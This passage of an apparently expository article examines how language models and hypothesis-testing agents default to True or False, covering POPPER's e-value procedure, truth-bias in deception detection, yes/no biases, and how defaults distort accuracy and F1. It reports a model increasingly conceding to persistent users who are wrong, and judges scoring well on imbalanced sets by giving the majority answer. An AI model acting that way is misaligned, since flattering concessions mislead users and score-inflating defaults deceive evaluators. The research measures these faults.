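The total has to reach 10 if α is 0.1. The conversion formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The published ZAP70 example fits κ = ½, which makes e equal to 1/(2√p):

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running total |
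|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interactions with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlation with the activity of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Effects of variants that change the gene's activity | No result | | |
| 4 | Links between rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

Multiplying 2.67 by 23.1 gives about 61.5, twice the published total. The numbers match if the system assigned the failed third test a p-value of 1, which halves the total. Either way, the total exceeds 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

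With this formula, any p-value above 0.25 lowers the total, so a test that produces no evidence against the null hypothesis counts against acceptance. A single test can reach 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. If the null hypothesis is "any rising numbers", a test like 8-10-12 would cut the total in half, because a Yes was certain and the p-value is therefore 1.

The error rate has a limit because evidence against a true null hypothesis doesn't grow on average. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-values are valid, the expected e-value is at most 1. *Popper handout*, a set of slides about the method, compares the e-value to a gambler's wealth. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games will end with at most $1 on average, whatever rule they use for stopping. They can end with $10 or more at most a tenth of the time, or the average would exceed $1. Likewise,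 POPPER can accept a false hypothesis at most a tenth of the time when α is 0.1, even though it decides after each test whether to continue.

Without such a rule, extra tests would raise the false-alarm rate. An agent that ran five independent tests and accepted the hypothesis if any p-value fell below 0.1 would accept 41% of false hypotheses.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with α set to 0.1. DiscoveryBench, which covers fields from sociology to engineering, supplied 86 true hypotheses, and the researchers made an equal number of false ones by shuffling columns of data. For each of two sets of hypotheses about genes, they used 20 true and 50 false. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the results were:

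| Hypotheses | False ones accepted | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

The 10.3% is slightly above the limit but well within the variation between runs. In the terms used for the 2020 agents, POPPER's accuracy was 90% to 92% on false hypotheses and 58% to 64% on true ones. The fixed agents in Pushblock had the opposite imbalance, with 76% on false hypotheses and 97% on true ones. The tasks are too different to show which system is better, but POPPER's default left more than a third of the true hypotheses unaccepted. Allowing more tests raised the share of true hypotheses it accepted while keeping errors under control.

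### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on errors depends on three assumptions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the effect each test is meant to detect must be absent. Each p-value must be valid given what the agents already knew when they chose the test. The decision to stop testing can depend only on the data used so far.

An agent can accept a false hypothesis because it ran an irrelevant test. If the hypothesis wrongly says that a gene affects interleukin-2, and the agent tests for an unrelated effect that happens to be real, it will get a low p-value and count it as support. The hypothesis-checking agent POPPER has a relevance check, which rates how strongly the hypothesis implies each proposed test. When Huang and colleagues removed this check, the share of false interleukin-2 hypotheses that POPPER accepted rose from 8.2% to 34.0%. The check is imperfect, and rated 85% of a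 sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

The underlying model also has to be good enough to design and carry out the tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same formula for combining evidence, POPPER accepted 78.0% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses and 83.5% of the true ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause of the failures that the researchers analyzed, accounting for 35.9%.

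Huang and colleagues also warn that if the model was trained on the dataset, it may be able to predict which tests will give low p-values, even though POPPER shows it only the column names. Ignoring failed analyses can cause a similar problem if analyses fail more often when the result would have been unfavorable.

Shuffling the data made sure the false hypotheses were false, but it also made them easier to reject than many false hypotheses about real data. A gene with no effect on interleukin-2 might still be correlated with it because both respond to the same infection. Shuffling removes such correlations, so the error rates don't measure how well POPPER handles them.

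Finally, the limit applies to each false hypothesis, not to the set of hypotheses that POPPER accepts. Huang and colleagues note that if 90% of the hypotheses are false and POPPER accepts 5% of those, more than 30% of its acceptances may be wrong. They measured that POPPER accepts roughly 10% of false hypotheses and 60% of true ones. At those rates, with 90% of the hypotheses still false, 60% of its acceptances would be wrong.

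## Which answer language models fall back on

POPPER's default answer is a deliberate part of its rule for accepting a hypothesis, whereas nobody chooses the default of a language model that is simply given a claim and asked for a verdict. Some models tend to answer True and others False, and the same model's tendency can change with the task and the wording of the question.

### Three leanings that look alike

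A model may answer "yes" too often for any of three reasons. It may tend to judge a claim true unless there is evidence against it, which is the tendency that produces Guess-True bias. It may tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may be biased toward the word "yes" itself, regardless of what "yes" means in the question.

Suppose a model has no useful evidence about the green switch and the door. Each leaning then predicts different answers:

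| Question | Tends to believe the claim | Tends to agree with the asker | Prefers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the green switch open the door? | Yes | No pull | Yes |
| Is it false that the green switch opens the door? | No | No pull | Yes |
| I doubt that the green switch opens the door. Does it? | Yes | No | Yes |

Most tests use only questions like the first, which can't distinguish a tendency to believe from a preference for "yes".

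### Hotel reviews and the lean towards True

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half deceptive, and asked whether each writer was telling the truth. They used a neutral prompt, one that raised the possibility of deception, and one that stated that half the reviews were deceptive, for a total of 4,800 judgments. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy on honest reviews, then on deceptive ones.

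| Model | Neutral | Deception raised | Base rate stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 75% / 59% | 74% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 86% / 53% | 39% / 80% | 52% / 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 95% / 10% | 80% / 42% | 81% / 32% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 96% / 7% | 98% / 8% | 85% / 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% / 10% | 98% / 12% | 97% / 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% / 33% | 74% / 43% | 61% / 50% |
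| DeepSeek V3 | 64% / 44% | 54% / 47% | 55% / 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% / 52% | 53% / 50% | 22% / 79% |

With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1 correctly identified nearly every honest review but at most a tenth of the deceptive ones. The reviews contain little usable evidence, so most of these judgments are close to undecided cases. In earlier work that Barkett and colleagues cite, people who were asked the neutral question judged honesty correctly only about 53% of the time.

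Barkett and colleagues define truth-bias as the share of all reviews that a model calls truthful. They paired a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one from each of three companies, leaving out o4-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Truth-bias averaged 59.3% for the reasoning models and 71.0% for the non-reasoning models. In DeepSeek's pair, however, the reasoning model R1 had the higher truth-bias, at 78.7% compared with 55.3% for V3.

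They also conclude that reasoning models are more truth-biased than people, but this depends on the prompt. People called 63.9% of messages truthful with the neutral prompt and 59.3% when they knew the base rate. The three paired reasoning models averaged 72.2% and 56.7%, so they exceeded people only with the neutral prompt. Including o4-mini would raise the 56.7% average to 61.6%, slightly above the 59.3% for people.

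The lopsided scores that Barkett and colleagues call sycophantic are better described as a tendency to believe the reviews, because none of the prompts gives the asker's opinion for the models to agree with. The order of the options could also have contributed. All three prompts mention deception before truthfulness, so a preference for the last option would have had the same effect.

The wording affected some models much more than others. When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet called truthful fell from 66.5% to 29.0%, while GPT-4.1's share fell only from 94.5% to 93.0%. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3 generally called more messages truthful when the prompt included material on truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty unless they have a reason for suspicion. Material on another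 theory, the verifiability approach, made them more likely to call messages lies in four of five datasets.

Even an accurate statement of the base rate can shift a model's answers too much. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and varied the stated share of each kind. Models with only pretraining adjusted their answers less than the stated shares justified, while most versions trained further as assistants adjusted them too much.

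The default answer can also reverse depending on the subject. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) tested models on financial claims in several languages. Every model scored above 0.85 on false statements and clearly lower on true ones. That fits a default of False, although the true statements may also have been harder to recognize.

### Yes/no questions and the lean towards "no"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions. The study covered five models and nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun worded each question in five ways. For example, the neutral version asked what type of sentence a text was, with "Definition" and "Other" as the options. Another version asked "Is the sentence defining a term?", and others asked whether the model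 agreed, didn't agree or disagreed that it was.

In English, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. The table gives counts out of 3,394 questions, with "Other" standing for the second option in every task:

| Model | Neutral: "Other" | Yes/no: "no" | Disagree: "no" | Disagree: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,390 | 2,004 |
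| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 734 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 1,605 | 1,789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 269 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,476 | 1,918 |

Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" means the sentence is a definition. Yet four of the five models gave more "no" answers to the disagree questions than "Other" answers to the neutral ones. Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

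The counts don't establish a preference for "no", because they compare answers with opposite meanings. In the disagree version, "yes" corresponds to "Other", and it became more common in all five models. A tendency to reject the description would explain the results at least as well. Some models may also have answered as if the word "disagree" were absent. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" 2,003 times to the plain yes/no questions and 2,004 times to the disagree questions, although the two should have had opposite answers.

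A rise in "no" answers also does not mean that a model says "no" too often. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option for 86% of the neutral questions, although that option was right only about half the time in the two largest English tasks. With the yes/no wording, its lean depended on the task. When Braun asked whether a sentence was defining a term, the model leaned heavily towards "yes", getting 98% of the true cases and 14% of the false ones right. When the question was whether a clause capped liability, it leaned towards "no", getting 66% of the true cases and 93% of the false ones right.

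In German and Polish, switching to yes/no questions did not consistently raise or lower the number of "no"-equivalent answers. The change ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish.

### Measurements on 2026 models

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used a design that can detect a preference for "yes" or "no". They asked 29 models simple inference questions, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party is certain to be there. Each question had a negated version, for example with "Is it false that" in place of "Is it true that", which reversed the correct answer. They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions where "no" was correct from its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct.

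Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. Size didn't predict the direction. From smallest to largest, the Qwen3 models had differences of +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. Hasan and colleagues turned off reasoning where they could, so these are the models' immediate answers.

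Testing a model on only one form of question can miss its default answer. Opus 4.7 seemed to have no default on questions without negation, where it was right 89% of the time when the conclusion followed and 87% of the time when it didn't. On negated questions, it answered "no" about 75% of the time whether or not the conclusion followed, so its answers carried almost no information about which was the case.

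Small changes in how a question was negated also affected the answers. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions that began with "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but to 84.5% when they began with "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". The two forms have the same literal meaning, but the second can sound like a request for agreement.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026; not the Huang behind POPPER) tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas to separate a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict. The prompts asked either whether the model approved of an action or whether it opposed it, and varied which answer came first. Other prompts replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and a bias of −0.21 from the order of the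 options, but no clear bias towards either verdict.

GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite profile. Without reasoning, its yes/no answers showed almost no lean, but the neutral labels showed a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. That pull fell to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting Huang tested. Of these effects, it is the closest to Guess-True bias, although moral dilemmas have no answer key for counting the errors it would cause.

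Sometimes a model leans towards or against the claim itself, rather than towards a particular answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) covers 16 models that judged whether using a tool was wise. Nearly all leaned towards "no". When the question was reversed in three ways, seven models still leaned against using the tool. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched sides every time, as they would if they preferred the word "no".

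How often models agree with the asker also depends on the wording. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about personal decisions such as what to call a cat. Each model judged both names, so a constant preference for "yes" would cancel out. On average, the models agreed 48% of the time with the question "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?". Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" than with the plain question, but 14 points more often with "maybe?". Telling the models "I've settled on Luna" before the plain question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in all but one model.

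These decisions have no correct answer, so they can't show whether agreeing makes a model less accurate. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), the users were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Under plain pressure, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 39.5% of the users who were right and 2.8% of those who were wrong. When users persisted, these rates rose to 82.8% and 21.3%. Persistence mainly made the model more likely to concede, since it distinguished right users from wrong ones about equally well in both conditions (d′, a standard measure of this, was 1.63 and 1.72).

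### When the model can decline to decide

A third option gives a model somewhere else to put its doubt. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had Llama 3.1 8B check 500 claims, first from memory and then with retrieved evidence:

| Verdict | From memory | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 |

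When answering from memory, the model chose "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims and "conflicting evidence" for another 7%, so a score based only on its "supported" and "refuted" verdicts would leave out more than half of the claims. When given evidence, it chose "not enough evidence" for only 2.4%, and most of the additional verdicts were "refuted". This doesn't prove that the model leans towards False, because most of the claims may have been false.

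Bakke and Heggelund also found a possible source of bias in the search for evidence. Their system has the model write imaginary fact-checking articles, then looks for real documents that resemble them. The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when asked for articles supporting the claim, compared with two claims when asked for articles refuting it. But asking for supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts by only four percentage points compared with the system's usual prompt.

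Newer models differ in how often they answer "not enough information". *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi et al., 2026) tested several models on scientific claims, each paired with the abstract of the paper it cited. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error and answered "supported" for 34% of the claims that the abstract did not settle. It classified 56% of those claims correctly, which leaves about 10% that it called contradicted, so it wrongly chose "supported" about three times as often as "contradicted".

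That comes close to measuring Guess-True bias directly, because the answer key marks these cases as undecided. But the dataset may have encouraged the error. GPT-3.5 produced the contradicted claims by negating real sentences from papers, so a claim without a negation may have looked supported.

Open models show a similar split in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which also tests scientific claims. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7% of the supported claims, but labeled only 2 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported. Mistral labeled 57 of those 152 as supported, along with 179 claims that the evidence didn't settle. Evaluators can't assume that a checker falls back on True, or that offering a third answer will prevent it. They have to measure which answer each model falls back on, using the kinds of claims and the wording it will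 be given in use.

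## What a default answer does to each kind of score

A default answer can add many points to one score and leave another unchanged. We can work out which scores it affects from how often the agent knows the answer and how often it answers True when it doesn't.

### An agent that knows or guesses

Suppose an agent settles a share k of its cases, always correctly. In the remaining 1 − k, it has no useful evidence and answers True with probability g. The value of g is 1 for an agent that always defaults to True, ½ for one that tosses a coin, and 0 for one that always defaults to False. Assume for now that k is the same for true and false hypotheses.

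When the hypothesis is true, the agent is right if it knows the answer or if it doesn't know and guesses True:

True-case accuracy = k + (1 − k)g

When the hypothesis is false, it is right if it knows or if it guesses False:

False-case accuracy = k + (1 − k)(1 − g)

Overall accuracy weights these two by how often each kind of hypothesis comes up. If p is the base rate, it equals p times the true-case accuracy plus 1 − p times the false-case accuracy, which simplifies to:

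Overall accuracy = k + (1 − k)[pg + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The part in square brackets is the share of the agent's guesses that turn out to be right. For an agent that knows the answer in 40% of cases, the formulas give:

| Answer when it doesn't know | True-case accuracy | False-case accuracy | Overall, 90% true | Overall, 50% true | Overall, 10% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always True | 100% | 40% | 94% | 70% | 46% |
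| Coin toss | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always False | 40% | 100% | 46% | 70% | 94% |

The agent knows the same amount in all three rows, but when it answers True by default, its overall accuracy ranges from 46% to 94%, depending on the test set.

### Why the default cancels on a balanced set

A habit of answering True makes no difference to the column for 50% true. When p is ½, the part in square brackets becomes ½g + ½(1 − g), which is ½ for any g, so overall accuracy is (1 + k)/2. For each point the agent gains on true hypotheses by defaulting to True, it loses a point on false ones.

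At other base rates, a default changes overall accuracy by 2(1 − k)(p − ½)(g − ½) compared with a coin toss. If an agent leans towards True, its overall accuracy rises only when most of the hypotheses are true. Its True-case accuracy rises at any base rate, by 30 points for the agent in the table.

Half the hypotheses in the 2020 worlds were true by design, so answering True by default when they didn't know could not have raised the agents' overall accuracy. It could only have raised their measured accuracy on true hypotheses and lowered it on false ones.

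The hotel reviews that Barkett and colleagues gave to language models were also half honest and half deceptive. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of them truthful and DeepSeek V3 called 60% truthful, but their overall accuracies were nearly the same, at 54.5% and 54.0%. The last two columns below show what three of the models would have scored on other mixes of honest and deceptive reviews if their accuracy on each kind had stayed the same.

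| Model | Honest reviews | Deceptive reviews | Overall, 50% honest | Overall, 90% honest | Overall, 10% honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 10% | 54.5% | 90.1% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 44% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 75% | 59% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 60.6% |

Barkett and colleagues cite a more extreme case from earlier work, in which GPT-3.5 correctly classified 99.75% of honest messages and 1.05% of deceptive ones, for an overall accuracy of 51.42%. Those figures imply that about 51% of the messages were honest, so a program that always answered "truthful" would also have scored about 51%.

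### When the guess is informed

The cancellation requires that undecided cases be true as often as false. That fails when one kind of hypothesis is easier to settle than the other. Suppose the agent settles a share s of the true hypotheses and a share r of the false ones. On a balanced set, its overall accuracy is then

½[1 + s + g(r − s)]

If r is larger than s, the agent removes more false hypotheses than true ones by refuting them, so most of the undecided cases are true. Guessing True then raises overall accuracy, as it did when the block was stuck against the wall (s = 0, r = 2/3).

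If s is larger than r, guessing True lowers overall accuracy. Suppose a true hypothesis usually produces a visible change and a false one usually produces none, so the agent settles 80% of true hypotheses but only 40% of false ones. On a balanced set, most of the undecided hypotheses are then false, and the agent scores 70% if it defaults to True and 90% if it defaults to False. Training on overall accuracy would therefore discourage defaulting to True here, provided the agent could tell which hypotheses were undecided.

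### How the base rate can reverse a ranking

The agent that knows 40% of the answers and defaults to True scores 0.4 + 0.6p, where p is the base rate of true hypotheses. A better-informed agent that knows 60% and tosses a coin for the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4 × ½, or 80%, at every base rate. The two scores are equal when p is two thirds.

| Base rate | Knows 40%, defaults to True | Knows 60%, tosses a coin |
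|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 67% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 94% | 80% |

If more than two thirds of the hypotheses are true, the agent that is worse at telling true from false ranks higher on overall accuracy. Similarly, o3 leads GPT-4.1 by 12.5 points on the balanced reviews, but GPT-4.1 would overtake it if more than 67% of the reviews were honest.

Answering False by default inflates accuracy in the same way when most hypotheses are false. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that labeled 1,000 responses from language models, 83 of which violated some rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught only 57% but cleared 92%. B has the higher overall accuracy, 90% to 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would have scored higher than both, at 91.7%.

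Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because its average accuracy on the two kinds of response is 81%, compared with 75% for B. With the same accuracy on each kind, A would also have higher overall accuracy than B if violations made up more than about 27% of the responses.

### Why F1 rewards answering True

Many evaluations report F1 instead of accuracy. It combines true-case accuracy with the share of the agent's True answers that are right. Let a be the number of true hypotheses it calls True, b the number of false ones it calls True, and c the number of true ones it calls False. Then

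F1 = 2a/(2a + b + c)

The formula leaves out the number of false hypotheses that the agent correctly rejects. Collot and colleagues call this a fatal flaw in a measure for choosing judges, because a judge can do badly on one class and still get a high score.

An agent that answers True to everything never calls a true hypothesis False, so c is zero. The share of its True answers that are right is simply the base rate, and its F1 works out as 2p/(1 + p):

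| Base rate | Accuracy of always answering True | F1 of always answering True |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

An agent that always answers True gets a perfect score on both measures when the set contains only true statements, even though it checks nothing. Testers can use such a set to find agents that wrongly reject true statements, but not to tell whether an agent that accepts them all can refute a false one.

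Defaulting to True also raises F1 on a balanced set, although it doesn't change overall accuracy. Of two agents that ignore the evidence, the one that tosses a coin gets an F1 of 0.50 and the one that always answers True gets 0.67, though both are right half the time. The agent that knows 40% of the answers has an accuracy of 70% with any default, but its F1 is 0.77 if it defaults to True, 0.70 if it tosses a coin and 0.57 if it defaults to False.

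As a result, the defaulting agent overtakes the better-informed one at a lower base rate on F1 (58%) than on accuracy (67%). If 60% of the hypotheses are true, the defaulting agent has the higher F1 and the better-informed agent has the higher accuracy.

F1 also depends on which answer the evaluator treats as positive. If that answer is False, an agent that always says True scores zero, because it never identifies a false hypothesis.

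### The same arithmetic in people

Psychologists found the same pattern in how people judge honesty. In 1999 Levine, Park and McCornack documented the "veracity effect", in which people judge honest messages more accurately than lies. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine attributes the effect to truth bias and warns that accuracy measured at one base rate of honest messages therefore doesn't carry over to another.

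*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. People correctly judged 61% of honest messages and 47% of lies, an average of 54%. Under the know-or-guess model, they would have known the answer only about 8% of the time.

On a balanced set, the veracity effect, the gap between accuracy on honest messages and accuracy on lies, equals twice the share of messages people call honest, minus one. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that people called about 57% of messages honest in Bond and DePaulo's data, which makes the gap 14 points (61% versus 47%). GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of the hotel reviews honest, so its gap was 89 points. The formula holds whatever the reason for the answers, so the gap alone can't show that people were guessing.

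Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, reports that suspicion makes people less accurate on truths and more accurate on lies, and that the gains and losses cancel out. Language models don't always follow this pattern. When Barkett and colleagues' prompt raised the possibility of deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall accuracy on the balanced reviews fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. A change in the model's default answer alone couldn't have caused this drop if its guesses were uninformed, so the prompt probably also affected how well it told the reviews apart.

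Park and Levine turned the veracity effect into a formula in 2001. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on honest messages times their share of all messages, plus the accuracy on lies times their share. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, overall accuracy rises linearly from 47% when every message is a lie to 61% when every message is honest.

For a single set of judgments, the formula is true by definition. It becomes a prediction when researchers use accuracies from one mix of messages to forecast the result for another, because it assumes that the two accuracies don't change with the mix. Serota (2011), in *Marketing Deception*, describes a 2006 test in which each group watched eight taped interviews, of which zero to eight were honest. Overall accuracy rose with the number of honest interviews, and the predicted values fell within the 95% confidence intervals.

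Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, found the linear effect in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, both for judges who took part in a conversation and for those who only watched. They were testing interpersonal deception theory, which holds that people are sensitive to whether the other person is lying, and that it matters whether they are interacting with that person. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* takes such results as evidence that people are largely insensitive to whether others are lying.

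Serota tried the formula on advertising. In his experiment, 1,507 American adults each judged eight product claims, of which zero to eight were true. Across all groups, they correctly judged 65.1% of the true claims and 53.9% of the false ones. The predictions below come from putting those two figures into the formula.

| True claims out of eight | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
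| 0 | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55.3% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 60.9% | 64.0% |
| 6 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| 7 | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 63.2% |

Every prediction is within four points of the observed accuracy, but the observed accuracy stops rising after five true claims. A curve fits the data better than a line, which suggests that people's accuracy on each kind of claim changed somewhat with the mix of true and false claims.

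The type of claim made a larger difference. People called 68.4% of claims true when the claims named a brand and concerned something a buyer could check before purchase, such as a price. Their accuracy on these claims was only 24.5% when all eight were false, and it rose by about 5.4 points for each true claim in the set. People called 50.2% of claims true when the claims were unbranded and a buyer could verify them only by using the product, and accuracy on these hardly changed with the number of true claims. The know-or-guess model predicts both results. Its line has slope (1 − k)(2g − 1), so accuracy rises steeply for people who tend to guess True and stays flat for those who guess True and False equally often.

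### Why rare false hypotheses hide the fault

A default of True may serve people well outside the laboratory. In his 2014 paper on truth-default theory (attached to Targow, 2020), Levine describes belief as partly a fallback for people who haven't found enough evidence of deception, which is close to a human version of Guess-True bias. He argues that the fallback is usually right because most communication is honest. In his 2021 article, he adds that trust is an advantage where people are mostly honest and being deceived does little harm.

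Testing a checker on mostly true statements also rewards answering True by default. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hypotheses are false. An agent that always answers True misses all 20 but is still 98% accurate, with an F1 of 0.990. Another agent that refutes all 20 but wrongly rejects 29 of the 980 true hypotheses (about 3%) scores slightly lower, with 97.1% accuracy and an F1 of 0.985.

When 2% of the hypotheses are false, an agent's answers on them can change its overall accuracy by at most two points. Raising accuracy on false cases from zero to 50% would add one point, and wrongly rejecting about ten more true hypotheses would cancel that gain. Developers who choose between versions by overall accuracy could therefore discard a large improvement in refutation because of a small loss elsewhere. With only 20 false cases, their estimate of how well each version refutes would also be imprecise.

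Collecting more false cases can be expensive, as Collot and colleagues point out for rare behaviors such as safety violations. They also note that evaluators don't know the right labels while they are assembling a test set. Discarding common cases to balance the set would waste labels evaluators already have. Imbalanced sets are therefore typical when evaluating judges, and a judge can score well on them by giving the majority answer whenever it is unsure.

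## How to tell a default answer from a harder question

The fixed Pushblock agents scored 96.9% on true hypotheses and 76.1% on false ones. The gap could come from answering True by default or from false hypotheses being harder to refute. A default could be fixed by changing what the agent answers when it is unsure, whereas harder false cases would require better tests or a better reading of their results.

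### Working backwards from two scores

The know-or-guess model predicts an agent's scores from the share of cases it knows, k, and the share of the remaining cases in which it guesses True, g. The formulas also work in reverse. Adding the two accuracies cancels out the guesses and leaves 1 + k, so

k = true-case accuracy + false-case accuracy − 1

The right-hand side is a standard statistic, Youden's J. The agent calls a false hypothesis True only when it doesn't know the answer and guesses True, so the false-alarm rate is (1 − k)g. Therefore

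g = false-alarm rate ÷ (1 − J)

For the fixed Pushblock agents, J is 0.969 + 0.761 − 1 = 0.73, and g is 0.239 ÷ 0.270 = 0.89. The same calculation for all the agents of 2020 gives:

| World | Agent | Knows (k) | Guesses True when unsure (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorSwitch | Fixed | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ColorSwitch | Finetuned | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Pushblock | Fixed | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Pushblock | Finetuned | 0.71 | 0.86 |
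| Crafting | Fixed | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Crafting | Finetuned | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Cartpole | Fixed | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Cartpole | Finetuned | 0.75 | 0.59 |

On this reading, the Pushblock agents had a strong default, the fixed Crafting agents had a weak one, and the finetuned Crafting agents had almost none. The fixed Crafting agents were nine points more accurate on true hypotheses than on false ones because they guessed True slightly more often than False across a large number of unknown cases. The gap equals (1 − k)(2g − 1), so it depends on the share of unknown cases as well as the strength of the default.

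All of this assumes that the agent knows the answer equally often for true and false hypotheses, which is exactly what is in doubt. Suppose instead that it settles a share s of the true hypotheses and a share r of the false ones. With unbiased guessing (g = ½), the Pushblock scores require s = 0.94 and r = 0.52. The agent then has no default and simply finds false hypotheses much harder. Other combinations fit too:

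| Guesses True when unsure | True hypotheses settled | False hypotheses settled |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 96% | 0% |
| 50% | 94% | 52% |
| 75% | 88% | 68% |
| 89% | 73% | 73% |
| 97% | 0% | 75% |

Every row gives 96.9% accuracy on true hypotheses and 76.1% on false ones. In the last row, the agent never confirms anything, refutes three quarters of the false hypotheses and answers True to nearly everything else, which is close to how an agent behaves when its block is stuck. Two scores can't determine three unknowns, and running more episodes would only measure the same two scores more precisely.

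### When evidence comes in degrees

The know-or-guess model also assumes that an agent either has the answer or has no information about it. Psychologists use such models for tests of whether people remember seeing an item before. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* describes the evidence in these models as all-or-none. That assumption fits an agent checking whether a door opens, but not a language model weighing several documents that partly disagree.

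Signal detection theory allows for degrees. It supposes that each episode leaves the agent with some amount of evidence for the hypothesis. The amounts for true hypotheses form one bell curve, and the amounts for false hypotheses form another, lower on the scale. The agent answers True if the amount exceeds a threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the centers, and a negative value means that the agent says True readily. Both use the width of the curves (their standard deviation) as the unit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives the usual formulas:

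d′ = z(true-case accuracy) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(true-case accuracy) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the fixed Pushblock agents, z(0.969) is 1.87 and z(0.239) is −0.71, which makes d′ about 2.6 and c about −0.6.

The two models can rank agents differently:

| Agent | k | d′ | c |
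|---|---|---|---|
| Pushblock, fixed | 0.73 | 2.58 | −0.58 |
| ColorSwitch, fixed | 0.73 | 2.37 | −0.38 |
| Crafting, finetuned | 0.81 | 2.63 | +0.05 |

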